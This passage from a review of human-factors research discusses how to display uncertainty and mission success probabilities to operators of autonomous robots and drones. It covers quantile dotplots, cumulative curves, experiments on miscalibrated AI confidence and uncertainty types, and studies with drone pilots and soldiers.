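| Error bar (95% interval) | A bar from 4:02 to 6:58 | The bar does not show it |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots stacked in a bell shape | Count the dots to the left of six minutes: 15 of 20 |
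| Hypothetical outcome plot | A line that keeps jumping to a new simulated completion time | Count how often it lands to the left of six minutes |

VIPARS gives its results as cumulative curves. An operator can also read such a curve from probability to time, by starting at 95% on the vertical axis, moving across to the curve and then down to 6:44 on the time axis. Turned upside down, the curve shows the chance that the robot is still working at each moment.

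A density plot needs more care because its height shows probability per minute rather than probability. An operator could mistake the peak of 0.53 per minute for a 53% chance of finishing at 5:30. The chance of finishing within three seconds of 5:30 is about 5%.

Kay, Kola and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016) so that people could count dots instead of judging areas. To draw 20 dots, the software finds the times by which 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5% of missions finish. It places a dot at each time and stacks neighbouring dots, so each dot represents a 5% chance. Using quantiles instead of random simulated times keeps the picture the same on every redrawing. An operator who can accept one late mission in ten counts two dots from the right and sets the deadline just before them, at about six and a half minutes.

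The precision of an estimate from a hypothetical outcome plot depends on how many frames the viewer watches. If each frame is an independent random draw, someone who watches eight frames has a 32% chance of seeing five or fewer on-time finishes. A viewer who sees so few would estimate the chance of success as below the threshold and wrongly defer.

Some missions may never finish. In the original worked example, the probability of finishing is at most 0.77, so a cumulative curve levels off there instead of reaching 100%, and a 20-dot plot can put five dots in a separate pile marked "does not finish". An error bar or density plot based only on the successful runs would hide these failures.

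### Misreading an interval

Error bars are compact and familiar, but even researchers who use them often misunderstand them. Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues describe two common mistakes in *Where Are You?* (2016). One is to treat the ends of the bar as hard limits. Hurricane maps, for example, show a cone that should contain the storm's path 66% of the time, yet people often assume the storm has little or no chance of leaving it. In the robot example, one mission in 40 takes longer than 6:58, the upper end of the bar.

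The other mistake is to assume that all values inside the bar are equally likely. Six minutes is 67% of the way along the robot's bar, so an operator who made this mistake would estimate a 67% chance of finishing in time and defer. The correct probability is 75%, because completion times cluster around the middle of the bar.

Operators can also mistake what the interval describes. The bar from 4:02 to 6:58 is a prediction interval, which covers the times of individual missions. A 95% confidence interval for the average of 100 simulated runs would run only from 5:21 to 5:39. An operator who mistook this narrower interval for the range of completion times would think missions were safely within the six-minute limit, although a quarter of them exceed it. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, cites evidence that confidence intervals can mislead people more than prediction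 intervals.

*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) notes that the width of an interval bar does not directly represent probability, unlike the dots in a dotplot or the area of a density, so the study added exact probabilities to the bar before comparing the three. For a deadline, a one-sided statement such as "95% of modelled missions finish by 6:44" is simpler, and it shows that some finish later.

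### Catching a bus with dots, curves and sentences

Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of them users of a bus-arrival app, to estimate probabilities such as the chance that a bus would arrive within ten minutes. Participants entered a raffle and earned nothing extra for accuracy. Each participant used four graphs: a density plot, 20 dots, 100 dots and a row of 50 stripes.

When the true probability was 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density or 100 dots, and 16 with the stripes. With 100 dots, people probably stopped counting and judged the area. Small stacks are easier because people can tell how many objects there are at a glance, up to about four. Participants were more confident in their estimates with 20 dots, but they rated the density's appearance higher, at 66 out of 100 compared with 43 for the 20 dots.

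An error of 11 points is still large for a launch decision. If the deadline is fixed, the display should print "75%" beside the graph, because even the best graph in this experiment was much less precise than a number.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions instead of estimates. They analysed data from 408 people, each of whom saw up to 40 forecasts and chose when to arrive at the bus stop. Participants earned coins for time spent on an enjoyable activity before leaving and for time at their destination, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. They were paid $1.25 plus a bonus of about $1 to $2.40 based on their coins. After each choice, participants learned when the bus had come.

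By the last trial, people who saw 50 dots were earning 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). The 50-dot group also made more consistent choices. People who saw a cumulative curve did almost as well, and better than people who saw densities or error bars. The researchers drew the curve upside down because riders want to know their chance of still catching the bus if they arrive at a given time.

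Participants who read a sentence saying that the bus had a 99% chance of arriving at a stated time or later did as well, on average, as those who saw 20 dots (a difference of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 2.0), although their choices varied slightly more. A sentence giving an 85% chance was little better than no uncertainty information.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a sentence works less well when its probability doesn't suit the stakes. But Wu and colleagues calculated that an ideal reader of the 85% sentence would have lost less than 2% of the value of the full forecast, compared with 5% to 7% for the 99% sentence. Missing information therefore can't explain why people did worse with 85%. They must have made poorer use of the information they had, perhaps because 85% sounded safer than it was. The 0.99 completion time in the drone swarm experiments resembles the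 successful 99% sentence, but this result doesn't establish that 99% is the best figure to show.

These gains look smaller when compared with Wu and colleagues' reference point, a fixed departure time that earns 90% to 96% of the best payoff. People who saw only the most likely arrival time earned about 92%, so the forecast helped them very little, while people who saw 50 dots got perhaps a little over half of the available gain. People also had little incentive to study the forecast, because using it perfectly across all 40 choices earned only 4 to 28 cents more than the best fixed time.

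People may need an explanation before they can use quantile dotplots. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with the dotplots and found them fuzzier than densities. In a second pilot, which included an explanation, participants ranked the dotplots as more concrete. Cumulative curves also take practice. Kay and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found these curves unfamiliar and had particular trouble estimating an average, because no visible feature of the curve marks it.

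### Animated outcomes and the distance between averages

The case for animation is strongest when people compare several uncertain quantities. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that people compared two or three such quantities more accurately with animated hypothetical outcome plots than with error bars or violin plots, which are mirrored density curves. In *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, Hullman adds that animation can show joint probabilities that would otherwise require many separate graphs. For a mission with limits on position and time, each frame could show where and when one simulated run ended. The operator would count the frames in which the run met both limits, instead of combining two curves as O'Brien and Arkin's control group had to.

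Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, found less benefit from animation in the fantasy sports experiment that Wu and colleagues reanalysed. The 622 participants each saw 32 charts of a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. For each chart, they estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay for the player. They received $1 plus a bonus of up to about $3 that depended on their decisions but not on their estimates.

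Estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with densities, 14.0 with animation and 14.8 with error bars. But densities without a marked average led to the least biased decisions overall. When the predicted scores had a narrow spread, people with plain dotplots paid for the player too readily. When the spread was wide, people paid too readily with every display. On average, they were equally likely to pay or not at a 72% chance of winning, when they should have required 82%. People with the animation were the least sensitive to differences between players, although the best and worst displays differed by only about one percentage point on that measure.

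Participants could answer the first question by counting the animation frames in which the team scored more with the player, but only 19 of the 121 animation users who gave informative descriptions of their method did this. The 20 frames took eight seconds to play, and many people may not have watched them all. An operator supervising several robots would probably watch even fewer.

Across all displays, 62% of the 442 people who gave informative descriptions judged the distance between the two sets of scores without mentioning their spread. Only 8% took the spread into account. Ignoring spread could also mislead an operator choosing the faster of two robots whose average times are 30 seconds apart. The distance between the averages looks the same whatever the spread, but the robot with the shorter average finishes first in 92% of missions if each robot's times have a standard deviation of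 15 seconds, and in only 68% if the standard deviation is 45 seconds.

Removing the marks for the averages would not solve this problem. Adding them made decisions only about two percentage points more biased, and many people tried to find the averages even when the chart didn't mark them. A line at the deadline may help more. Kale and colleagues' charts had a line at the score needed to win, and 36% of people described judging how much of the distribution lay beyond it, which was the best cue for the decision. The experiment didn't test charts without the line, so the line's effect is uncertain.

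Showing individual outcomes can also stop people from seeing a pattern that the data do not support. In an example from *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), an upward trend across several groups disappears from a set of dotplots when the uncertainty is high. An operator who compares robots using dotplots might be less likely to rank them by small differences in average time.

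### Showing where something might be

A map can show an uncertain position as a circle with a sharp edge or as a patch that fades outwards. Hegarty and colleagues compared the two in two experiments, with 85 and 52 students, who clicked on a map to show where they thought they were. The students knew only that a larger symbol meant more uncertainty, and they received no reward for accuracy.

With a single symbol, most students clicked the centre. In the second experiment, where everyone used both symbols, repeated clicks varied by about 9 pixels with the faded patch and 14 with the circle, probably because the patch is darkest at its centre. In another task, students had to combine a position from their own phone with one from a friend's. Their clicks varied by 23 pixels with the patches and 13 with the circles, whose sharp edges make it easier to see which is larger.

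The symbols did not change how students combined the positions. Nearly half chose a point closer to the more certain position, and about a quarter ignored the uncertainty and picked the midpoint. The best estimate weights each position in proportion to the other's variance. If one sensor has a standard deviation of 1 metre and another 2 metres, the first gets a weight of 4/5. When their readings are 3 metres apart, the best estimate lies 0.6 metres from the first. When they are 15 metres apart, one sensor is almost certainly wrong, so averaging the readings makes no sense. Software can calculate the average, but the display should still show the operator such a large disagreement.

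Designers who want a circle to contain 95% of a two-dimensional bell curve need a radius of about 2.45 standard deviations. Hegarty and colleagues describe their circles as 95% intervals and drew them with a radius of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of a bell curve along a line but only 86% of a two-dimensional one. Suppose a robot must stop within 10 metres of its goal, and its stopping points are centred on the goal with a standard deviation of 5 metres in each direction. A two-standard-deviation circle would match the limit exactly, and an operator who took it for a 95% region would overestimate the chance of success by nine percentage points.

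Military researchers have long studied such displays for operators. Herman, Ornstein and Bahrick published an early search-and-attack experiment in 1964 as *Operator Decision Performance Using Probabilistic Displays of Object Location*, and *Correction* (1965) is a notice about it in an engineering journal. Thirty years later, Kirschenbaum and Arruda found that experienced submarine officers estimated a target's range more accurately when they saw the uncertainty about its position as a graphic than when they read it in words. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) compare this with the benefit of degraded or blended icons in a radar identification task. They note that both tasks were spatial, so the advantage of graphics may not extend to completion times.

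A moving map can also show uncertainty about what an object is. In *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011), people played a missile-defence game in which they decided whether to destroy objects that might be missiles, birds or planes. Some icons became more transparent as the classification became less certain, and some showed a numerical probability.

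People scored highest when they could switch between ways of drawing the icons, and adding the numbers had little effect. When they had probabilities in either form, they acted while objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Acting early makes sense if missing a missile is much worse than destroying a plane, but otherwise the display could encourage people to act too soon. Switching helped these players, whereas people in the vehicle-planning experiments often left an optional display closed. Players in a fast game may have had more reason to look for a clearer view.

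### Matching the graph to the question

To judge whether a mission will finish by a fixed time, an operator needs the printed probability more than any graph. If the operator can change the deadline, a cumulative curve or a 20-dot plot with a movable deadline line would show how much each extra minute raises the probability of finishing in time. The software should update the printed probability as the line moves, so that the operator doesn't have to estimate it by eye.

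The question "How late could it be?" has no answer until the operator chooses an acceptable risk. Kay and colleagues built a prototype slider that changes the displayed arrival time to match a chosen risk, but they did not test it. Twenty dots are enough for risks of 5% or more, but they cannot show a risk of one in 100. For that, the operator needs the upper end of a cumulative curve or a sentence such as "99% of modelled missions finish by 7:15".

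When a robot's position is uncertain, a faded patch suits finding the most likely spot, and sharp circles suit comparing two estimates. Neither shows the probability that the robot is inside a permitted area. The display could draw the area's boundary and print that probability beside it, perhaps with simulated stopping points that the operator can count.

None of these graphs shows model confidence, so the display needs to show it separately. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) found that stating a forecaster's confidence affected people's decisions most when the forecast was near the decision boundary.

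## Experiments with wrong confidence figures and with uncertainty about the figure

Even a clearly displayed probability misleads the operator if it is wrong. In the worked example, if the model overestimates the robot's success rate per attempt, the display can show 0.75 when the true probability is 0.63, and the operator then launches a mission that should be deferred.

Operators would need a long record to discover this error themselves. Even if every mission were identical, they would need about 110 missions to have an 80% chance of telling a 63% success rate from a 75% one. Researchers studying AI advice have tested how people respond to figures that are consistently too high or too low, although these figures usually give the chance that the advice is right, not the chance that a mission will succeed.

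### Following confident advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's suggested answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. A phrase beside each suggestion described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

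The researchers classed the AI's suggestions on eight puzzles as calibrated, meaning right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They classed seven as miscalibrated, meaning wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The AI expressed moderate confidence on the other five.

Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). When the advice was wrong, people who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up if the AI's confidence was high. When the advice was right, people who had started with a wrong answer accepted the advice more than half the time at high confidence and less than half the time at low confidence.

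This definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one, under which a tool's 90% figures are well calibrated if they are wrong one time in ten. Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their calibrated puzzles therefore show how much people gain when confidence always separates right advice from wrong, which no real tool can achieve. Because wrong advice with high confidence is always miscalibrated under this definition, the experiment cannot separate the effect of miscalibration from that of high confidence. The simplest explanation of the results is that people tended to follow confident advice whether or not it was right.

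Participants probably did not notice the errors. They rated calibrated advice slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed the mismatch. But the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was five times as large (2.48 compared with 1.87), so the small difference could come from a larger share of high-confidence phrases in the calibrated advice. It could also come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same ones in the same order.

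### Telling people that the figure is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether they had noticed a mismatch between an AI's confidence and its accuracy. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Without the AI, people were right about 65% of the time.

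Each group had 42 people, who judged ten practice photos, answered a questionnaire and then judged 30 more photos without feedback. A second experiment repeated this with 126 new people, but during practice the researchers told them whether the AI's confidence was too low, accurate or too high, showed them the correct answer to each photo, and gave them the AI's overall accuracy.

In the table, misuse means following wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

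| Average confidence shown | Help during practice | People who identified the error | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 12 of 42 | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32 of 42 | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 11 of 42 | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
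| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31 of 42 | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

Without help, 23 of the 84 people with a miscalibrated AI identified the error, compared with about 28 expected from guessing among the questionnaire's three answers. With help, 63 of 84 identified it, so a quarter forgot or disbelieved what the researchers had told them.

Knowing about the error did not lead people to correct for it. When the AI's confidence was too high, people who received help followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. Their gain in accuracy was 0.8 points larger than without help (95% interval about −2.4 to 4.0). Excessive confidence had reduced this gain by 4.7 points in the first experiment, so the help may have recovered most of that loss or slightly increased it.

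The figures were ten points too high on average, so participants could in principle have subtracted ten and used them as before. Instead, they seem to have lowered their opinion of the AI as a whole. They trusted its predictions less with help than without it (4.4 compared with 5.2), although the predictions were no less accurate.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and this 20-point gap was twice the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the average confidence of 80% would get 60%, and could reasonably prefer their own judgment. The practice results gave participants a better figure, but Li and colleagues introduced the warning and the results together, so the experiment cannot show which one people used.

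If developers know the size of an error, they should therefore correct the figure instead of warning about it. For example, if missions rated at 75% have succeeded 63% of the time, the display should show 63% so that the operator doesn't have to adjust the figure. A warning is more useful when the developers have reason to doubt the model but don't yet know how large its error is.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

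A display could also show how far the probability may be off. Researchers call such doubt about the model epistemic uncertainty. They call randomness, such as whether a wheel slips, aleatoric uncertainty.

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. In the first of two experiments, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimates. Half learned that the width of the range came from variation in the data, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Only people who passed a comprehension test took part.

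The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the middle of the AI's range. Someone who moves from $200,000 to $250,000 when the range is centred on $300,000 scores 0.5 for moving half the distance. People relied less on wider ranges. The explanation for the width made no significant difference, though reliance fell somewhat more steeply when the explanation was lack of knowledge (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues base part of their conclusions on this trend, although it could easily be due to chance.

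Participants also had no good reason to treat the two explanations differently, because the simulated AI's errors grew with the width of the range in the same way under both. The result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore the distinction when it matters.

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Half saw only the range, and half also saw separate ratings, from very low to very high, for uncertainty due to randomness and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Average reliance was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, not a significant difference. An exploratory analysis found that people with the ratings rejected advice more often when uncertainty was high (adjusted p = 0.026 for randomness and 0.053 for lack of knowledge). Holstein and colleagues interpret this as more critical evaluation of the advice, but they did not check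 whether the final estimates were more accurate, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. They also did not measure how confident people felt.

In both experiments, people changed their estimates much less when their first estimate already lay inside the AI's range, and a wider range is more likely to contain it. An operator can therefore mistake greater uncertainty for agreement. For example, an operator who expects a 74% chance of success and then sees "63% to 75%" might take the range as confirmation and launch.

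*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used AI predictions of health insurance costs. Information about either kind of uncertainty made people rely less on the predictions, and information about randomness had the larger effect. The first house-price experiment showed the opposite trend, so it is unclear which kind people take more seriously.

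Operators who responded like the participants of Asrzad and colleagues would be making a mistake, because the mission success probability already accounts for randomness. An operator who lowers the 0.75 because wheels sometimes slip counts the slipping twice. Doubt about the model is a better reason to adjust the figure. Randomness and doubt about the model also call for different actions. More test runs can reduce doubt about how often the wheels slip, but only a different robot, route or floor will make them slip less. The house-price participants could only revise their estimates, so those experiments did not test whether the distinction helps people choose what to do next.

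### Ranges, bands and statements without numbers

When a single figure is given as a range, most people seem to take the middle. In *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, McDowell and Kause (2021) showed 1,717 people evidence about two invented allergy drugs. For one drug, some participants read that 40 in 100 patients would have a strong reaction, compared with 50 in 100 on a placebo. A second group saw a range of 30 to 50, and a third saw two studies that had found 30 and 50. A fourth group read that there were not enough studies to estimate the number. Participants saw the information in a table, a bar graph or an icon array, and then gave their best estimate.

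About 65% of the people who saw a range gave its exact midpoint, and another 11% gave a number within five of it. 6% chose the upper end and 6% the lower. Estimates from people who saw a range varied little more than those from people who saw a single number. Results did not differ significantly between the table, graph and icon array.

People who read that there were not enough studies gave estimates that varied much more and were mostly optimistic. Half guessed that the drug would prevent at least 20 reactions per 100 patients. McDowell and Kause suggest that people assume a treatment must work if researchers are testing it. Operators might likewise assume that a robot is fairly reliable because someone has proposed sending it. If so, removing an untrustworthy probability from the screen would leave them with their own guess, which may be worse.

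A range is harder to use when it is shown as a band around a changing forecast. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Participants used it without uncertainty information, with a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, and with the band plus a comparison of past forecasts with actual results.

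When participants had to find the days that needed action, they averaged at least 0.94 with every version, on a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrong ones. When they had to find the days with the most or least uncertainty, their average scores were between 0.28 and 0.50. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained it.

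The band also made people feel less confident in their decisions. Confidence averaged 5.00 out of 7 without it and 3.94 with it, a significant difference. With the past results added, confidence averaged 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either. Participants always used that version last, so any increase from 3.94 could also reflect practice.

Lower confidence would be an improvement if people had been too confident before, but this experiment cannot show whether they were. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and confidence was not significantly related to how well people answered. In the interviews, one participant raised a more practical problem, asking "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues propose, but have not tested, displays that warn in words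 when uncertainty passes a threshold, suggest an action and show the details on demand.

*Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) provides better evidence for including some uncertainty information than for limiting it. In the study, 101 health professionals and advanced medical students received AI diagnoses with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts improved people's understanding of the system and their mental workload, and these two improvements accounted for the effects on appropriate reliance. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount is best. However, the difference they report between the two amounts is that only the moderate one made the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency did not account for the effects on reliance.

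### Trust in the number, trust in its source and good decisions

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the experiments had found no effect, and the overall result was the same in the seven with the fewest methodological problems. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so they are only indirect evidence about how showing uncertainty affects an operator's trust in a tool they have used for months.

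Showing uncertainty about a number can slightly lower trust in the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Adding a range to COVID-19 statistics may have made the numbers seem a little less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in their source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* combined four experiments to compare ranges with statements of uncertainty in words. Ranges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations. The average drop across both formats was 0.34, so words must have lowered trust more. Words also increased people's sense of uncertainty about twice as much as ranges did.

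The effect of showing uncertainty may also depend on the reason given for it. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covered 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas reporting disagreement between experts had a small negative effect (−0.12). If one verification model gives 0.63 and another gives 0.75, operators might therefore find a single range with an explanation slightly more credible than two competing results. But effects this small should not decide the design if showing the competing results would help the operator find the error.

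Showing uncertainty from the start could help preserve users' trust in the tool after a bad outcome. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which people learned that a vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had first been given a message that expressed uncertainty. An operator who had seen "75%, possibly as low as 63%" might likewise lose less trust in the tool after several failures than one who had seen only "75%".

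These trust results do not show whether people decide well. In the first photo experiment, trust was about the same in all three groups, although people shown miscalibrated confidence figures made worse use of the advice and gained less accuracy. Participants who read that there were not enough studies of a drug trusted the information less than those who saw a single number, but they were no less willing to take the drug. Hospital staff felt less confident when they saw the band, but their trust and their performance on the basic questions did not change significantly. In the health insurance experiment, satisfaction rose slightly while reliance fell. A test of a verification display therefore needs to measure launch decisions directly.

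### Showing that 0.75 may be 0.63

Suppose a wet floor reduces the grip of the robot's wheels, lowering the success rate of each attempt from 60% to 50%. The model assumes a dry floor, and the verification software has no information that the floor may be wet. The table compares four ways to warn the operator.

| Display | Status | What the operator still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "63% to 75%" | Researchers have tested ranges for medical evidence, public statistics and house prices | Which values in the range are more likely |
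| "75%, low model confidence" | Researchers have tested similar warnings about AI advice | How much to subtract from 75% |
| "75%. The model assumes a dry floor, but the floor may be wet" | Proposal; experiments on similar caveats have mostly measured trust | Whether the floor is wet and how much that matters |
| "75% if the floor is dry, 63% if it is wet" | Proposal | Whether the floor is wet |

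Researchers have tested some of these displays in other settings, but no experiment seems to have compared them for deciding whether to launch a robot mission.

Most people who see the interval will probably think of its midpoint, 69%, and defer, which is right if the two ends are equally likely. But if the floor is nine times as likely to be dry as wet, the average is about 74%, and deferring gives up a mission worth about 8. The display should therefore include the best estimate, as in "74%, could be 63% to 75%". An interval also covers only the errors the analyst thought of.

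The low-confidence label is shorter but leaves the operator to decide how much to lower the figure. An operator who subtracts three points from 75% will launch, while one who subtracts five will defer. The photo experiments suggest that such a warning may also make people reject good missions, especially if it appears when the model is sound.

Another weakness of colour-coded labels is that their effect depends on where the designer puts the boundaries. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customer emails from a list ranked by a simulated AI. One group saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal and the other as a traffic light. For two emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

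In one of these cases, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the traffic light showed yellow for the wrong reply and red for the correct one. People did better with the decimals (96% correct) than with the lights (84%). In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. People did better with the lights (88%) than with the decimals (66%), perhaps because seeing two identical colours prompted them to check. Neither difference would be significant after a strict correction for the nine emails that Markus and colleagues compared, but the cases illustrate how the same colour scheme can hide a useful difference between scores or remove a misleading one.

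A list of violated assumptions tells the operator what to check or change. It would also meet the request of nine of the 16 hospital staff for explanations of the forecasts. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* notes that medical prediction tools often state why a number may not apply to a particular patient, and that studies of such caveats and of ranges have often found no effect on trust. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that operators would adjust their decisions by the right amount. A long list could also hide the one assumption that matters. In the vehicle-planning experiments, symbols that revealed a missing condition did not help people reject more of the wrong advice.

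Verification software could do part of this work by rerunning the model with the doubtful assumption changed. The operator would see the reason for the doubt and its effect on the mission, and could look at the floor to find out which figure applies. The software should show both figures only when they fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, as they do here.

Sometimes the software can detect that conditions do not match the model but cannot identify the cause, as when a robot falls behind schedule on ground it cannot sense. The software then cannot compute a second figure by changing an assumption. The display could instead replace the computed probability with the robot's record in unfamiliar conditions, for example "No valid prediction. This robot succeeded in 12 of 20 missions in new buildings". This is also only a proposal, but it would give the operator a number to start from,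 unlike the message that said only that there were not enough studies.

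## Evidence from interviews, prototypes and operational practice

Few of the experiments so far involved professional operators of autonomous systems. Interviews, prototypes and operational practice show what these operators ask for and do, but they are weaker evidence of which display leads to better decisions. Drone operators ask mainly for status, trends and causes. Satellite operators already act on computed probabilities, but worse data can make a collision look less likely.

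### What drone operators ask for

In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six male drone pilots. Three worked in universities, two in industry and one in the military, and they had each logged between 6 and 400 hours. Each described a real operation, such as a search or a flight over a volcano, and explained what he knew, what he did, what information he had and when he trusted the drone.

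The researchers sorted the operators' remarks about trust into categories. Operators most often mentioned their own experience with the drone (27 times), followed by its current status (22 times). These counts are rough because the questions prompted many of the remarks, and two other raters at first agreed with the main rater only about 40% of the time.

The remarks themselves are more useful to a designer. One operator had watched an airspeed reading stay at 15 metres per second when it should have been much higher, and he didn't know why. Another thought a simple trend line would help with a swarm, but warned against giving the operator too much information. A third said if half a swarm suddenly landed, he would need to know whether this was a sensible precaution.

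None of the six operators interviewed had flown a swarm, so their remarks about swarms were guesses. Gu and colleagues cite these interviews as the reason for adding a mission success probability to their swarm display. The operators had asked what the drones were doing and whether anything was wrong, but nobody asked for a probability in the published quotations. People may not request something they have never seen, so this is not evidence against showing one. The operators' questions do suggest that the probability should appear with the status information and not replace it, because an operator who sees the figure drop will want to know which drone is in trouble.

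Professional operators can also help make tests realistic. *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations* (Naiseh, 2022) describes a workshop in which 11 operators and designers wrote three scenarios for testing swarms. Researchers could use such scenarios to test whether showing operators a probability helps them.

### Text or images for soldiers

In the US Army study *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) measured preferences by recording what people chose. The participants were 29 soldiers from an officer candidate school, who had little experience with robots. Each watched a simulated street for armed people while a robot travelled a separate route. They could request a report from the robot as text giving the number of threats, or as a camera image with boxes around the threats.

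Seventeen soldiers requested text more often and 12 requested images more often, but this did not differ significantly from an even split. Most had a stable preference, as 22 used the same format more often on at least six of the eight routes. But 25 used both formats at some point, so a display could open in the operator's preferred format and keep the other available.

Some soldiers said text was quicker because they didn't have to count the threats. This advantage depended on the task, in which three or more threats meant the robot's surroundings were unsafe. An image might be better for judging whether a threat blocked the robot's path.

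The soldiers requested a report about every 12 seconds on average. This doesn't show how often operators want updates in general, because the soldiers had to request reports repeatedly to follow a rule that three unsafe reports in a row made a route unsafe. They made fewer requests when their own street was busiest (9.2 per route, compared with 12.9 when it was moderately busy). Barber and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should adjust its reports to the soldier's other work instead of sending them at fixed intervals.

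In another part of the study, the robot asked the soldiers which building to watch or which route to take. Each question appeared in two designs.

| Question | Design | Correct answers | Usability (0–100) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Boxes around the buildings | 57% | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| Building | Boxes, greyed-out surroundings and a more detailed aerial view | 45% | 81.4 | 12.9 |
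| Route | Long arrows along each route | 72% | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| Route | Short arrows showing only the direction | 55% | 79.8 | 13.3 |

The soldiers rated the second building design significantly more usable but answered significantly fewer questions correctly with it. Choosing a display by usability ratings alone would therefore have favoured the design that was worse for accuracy. The same caution applies to the time students spent on the VIPARS curves.

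The long arrows helped soldiers answer the route question correctly more often but significantly increased their workload. The arrows showed the soldiers the obstacles along each route and where it ended, so they could see the consequences of each choice. Because the simulation paused during these questions, the study did not measure whether the extra effort would have distracted soldiers from watching the street.

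### A risk score for pilots with four drones

NASA researchers tested a display that came closer to showing a mission success probability. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues recruited ten certified drone pilots, nine of whom had also flown crewed aircraft. Each pilot supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, in two 15-minute missions with a software assistant and two without it. In each pair, a battery drained unusually fast in one mission, and worsening weather affected all the drones in the other.

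The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100, coloured green below 50, yellow from 50 to 79 and red from 80. A small graph showed the previous four minutes. The assistant sent a chat message when the score changed and recommended an action once the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" or hover over the score to see the reasons.

All ten pilots acted on both problems with the assistant, while two acted on the battery problem and five on the weather without it. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance, but a standard test for paired outcomes gives p = 0.008 for the battery problem and p = 0.06 for the weather. The published response times understate the benefit because they leave out pilots who never responded.

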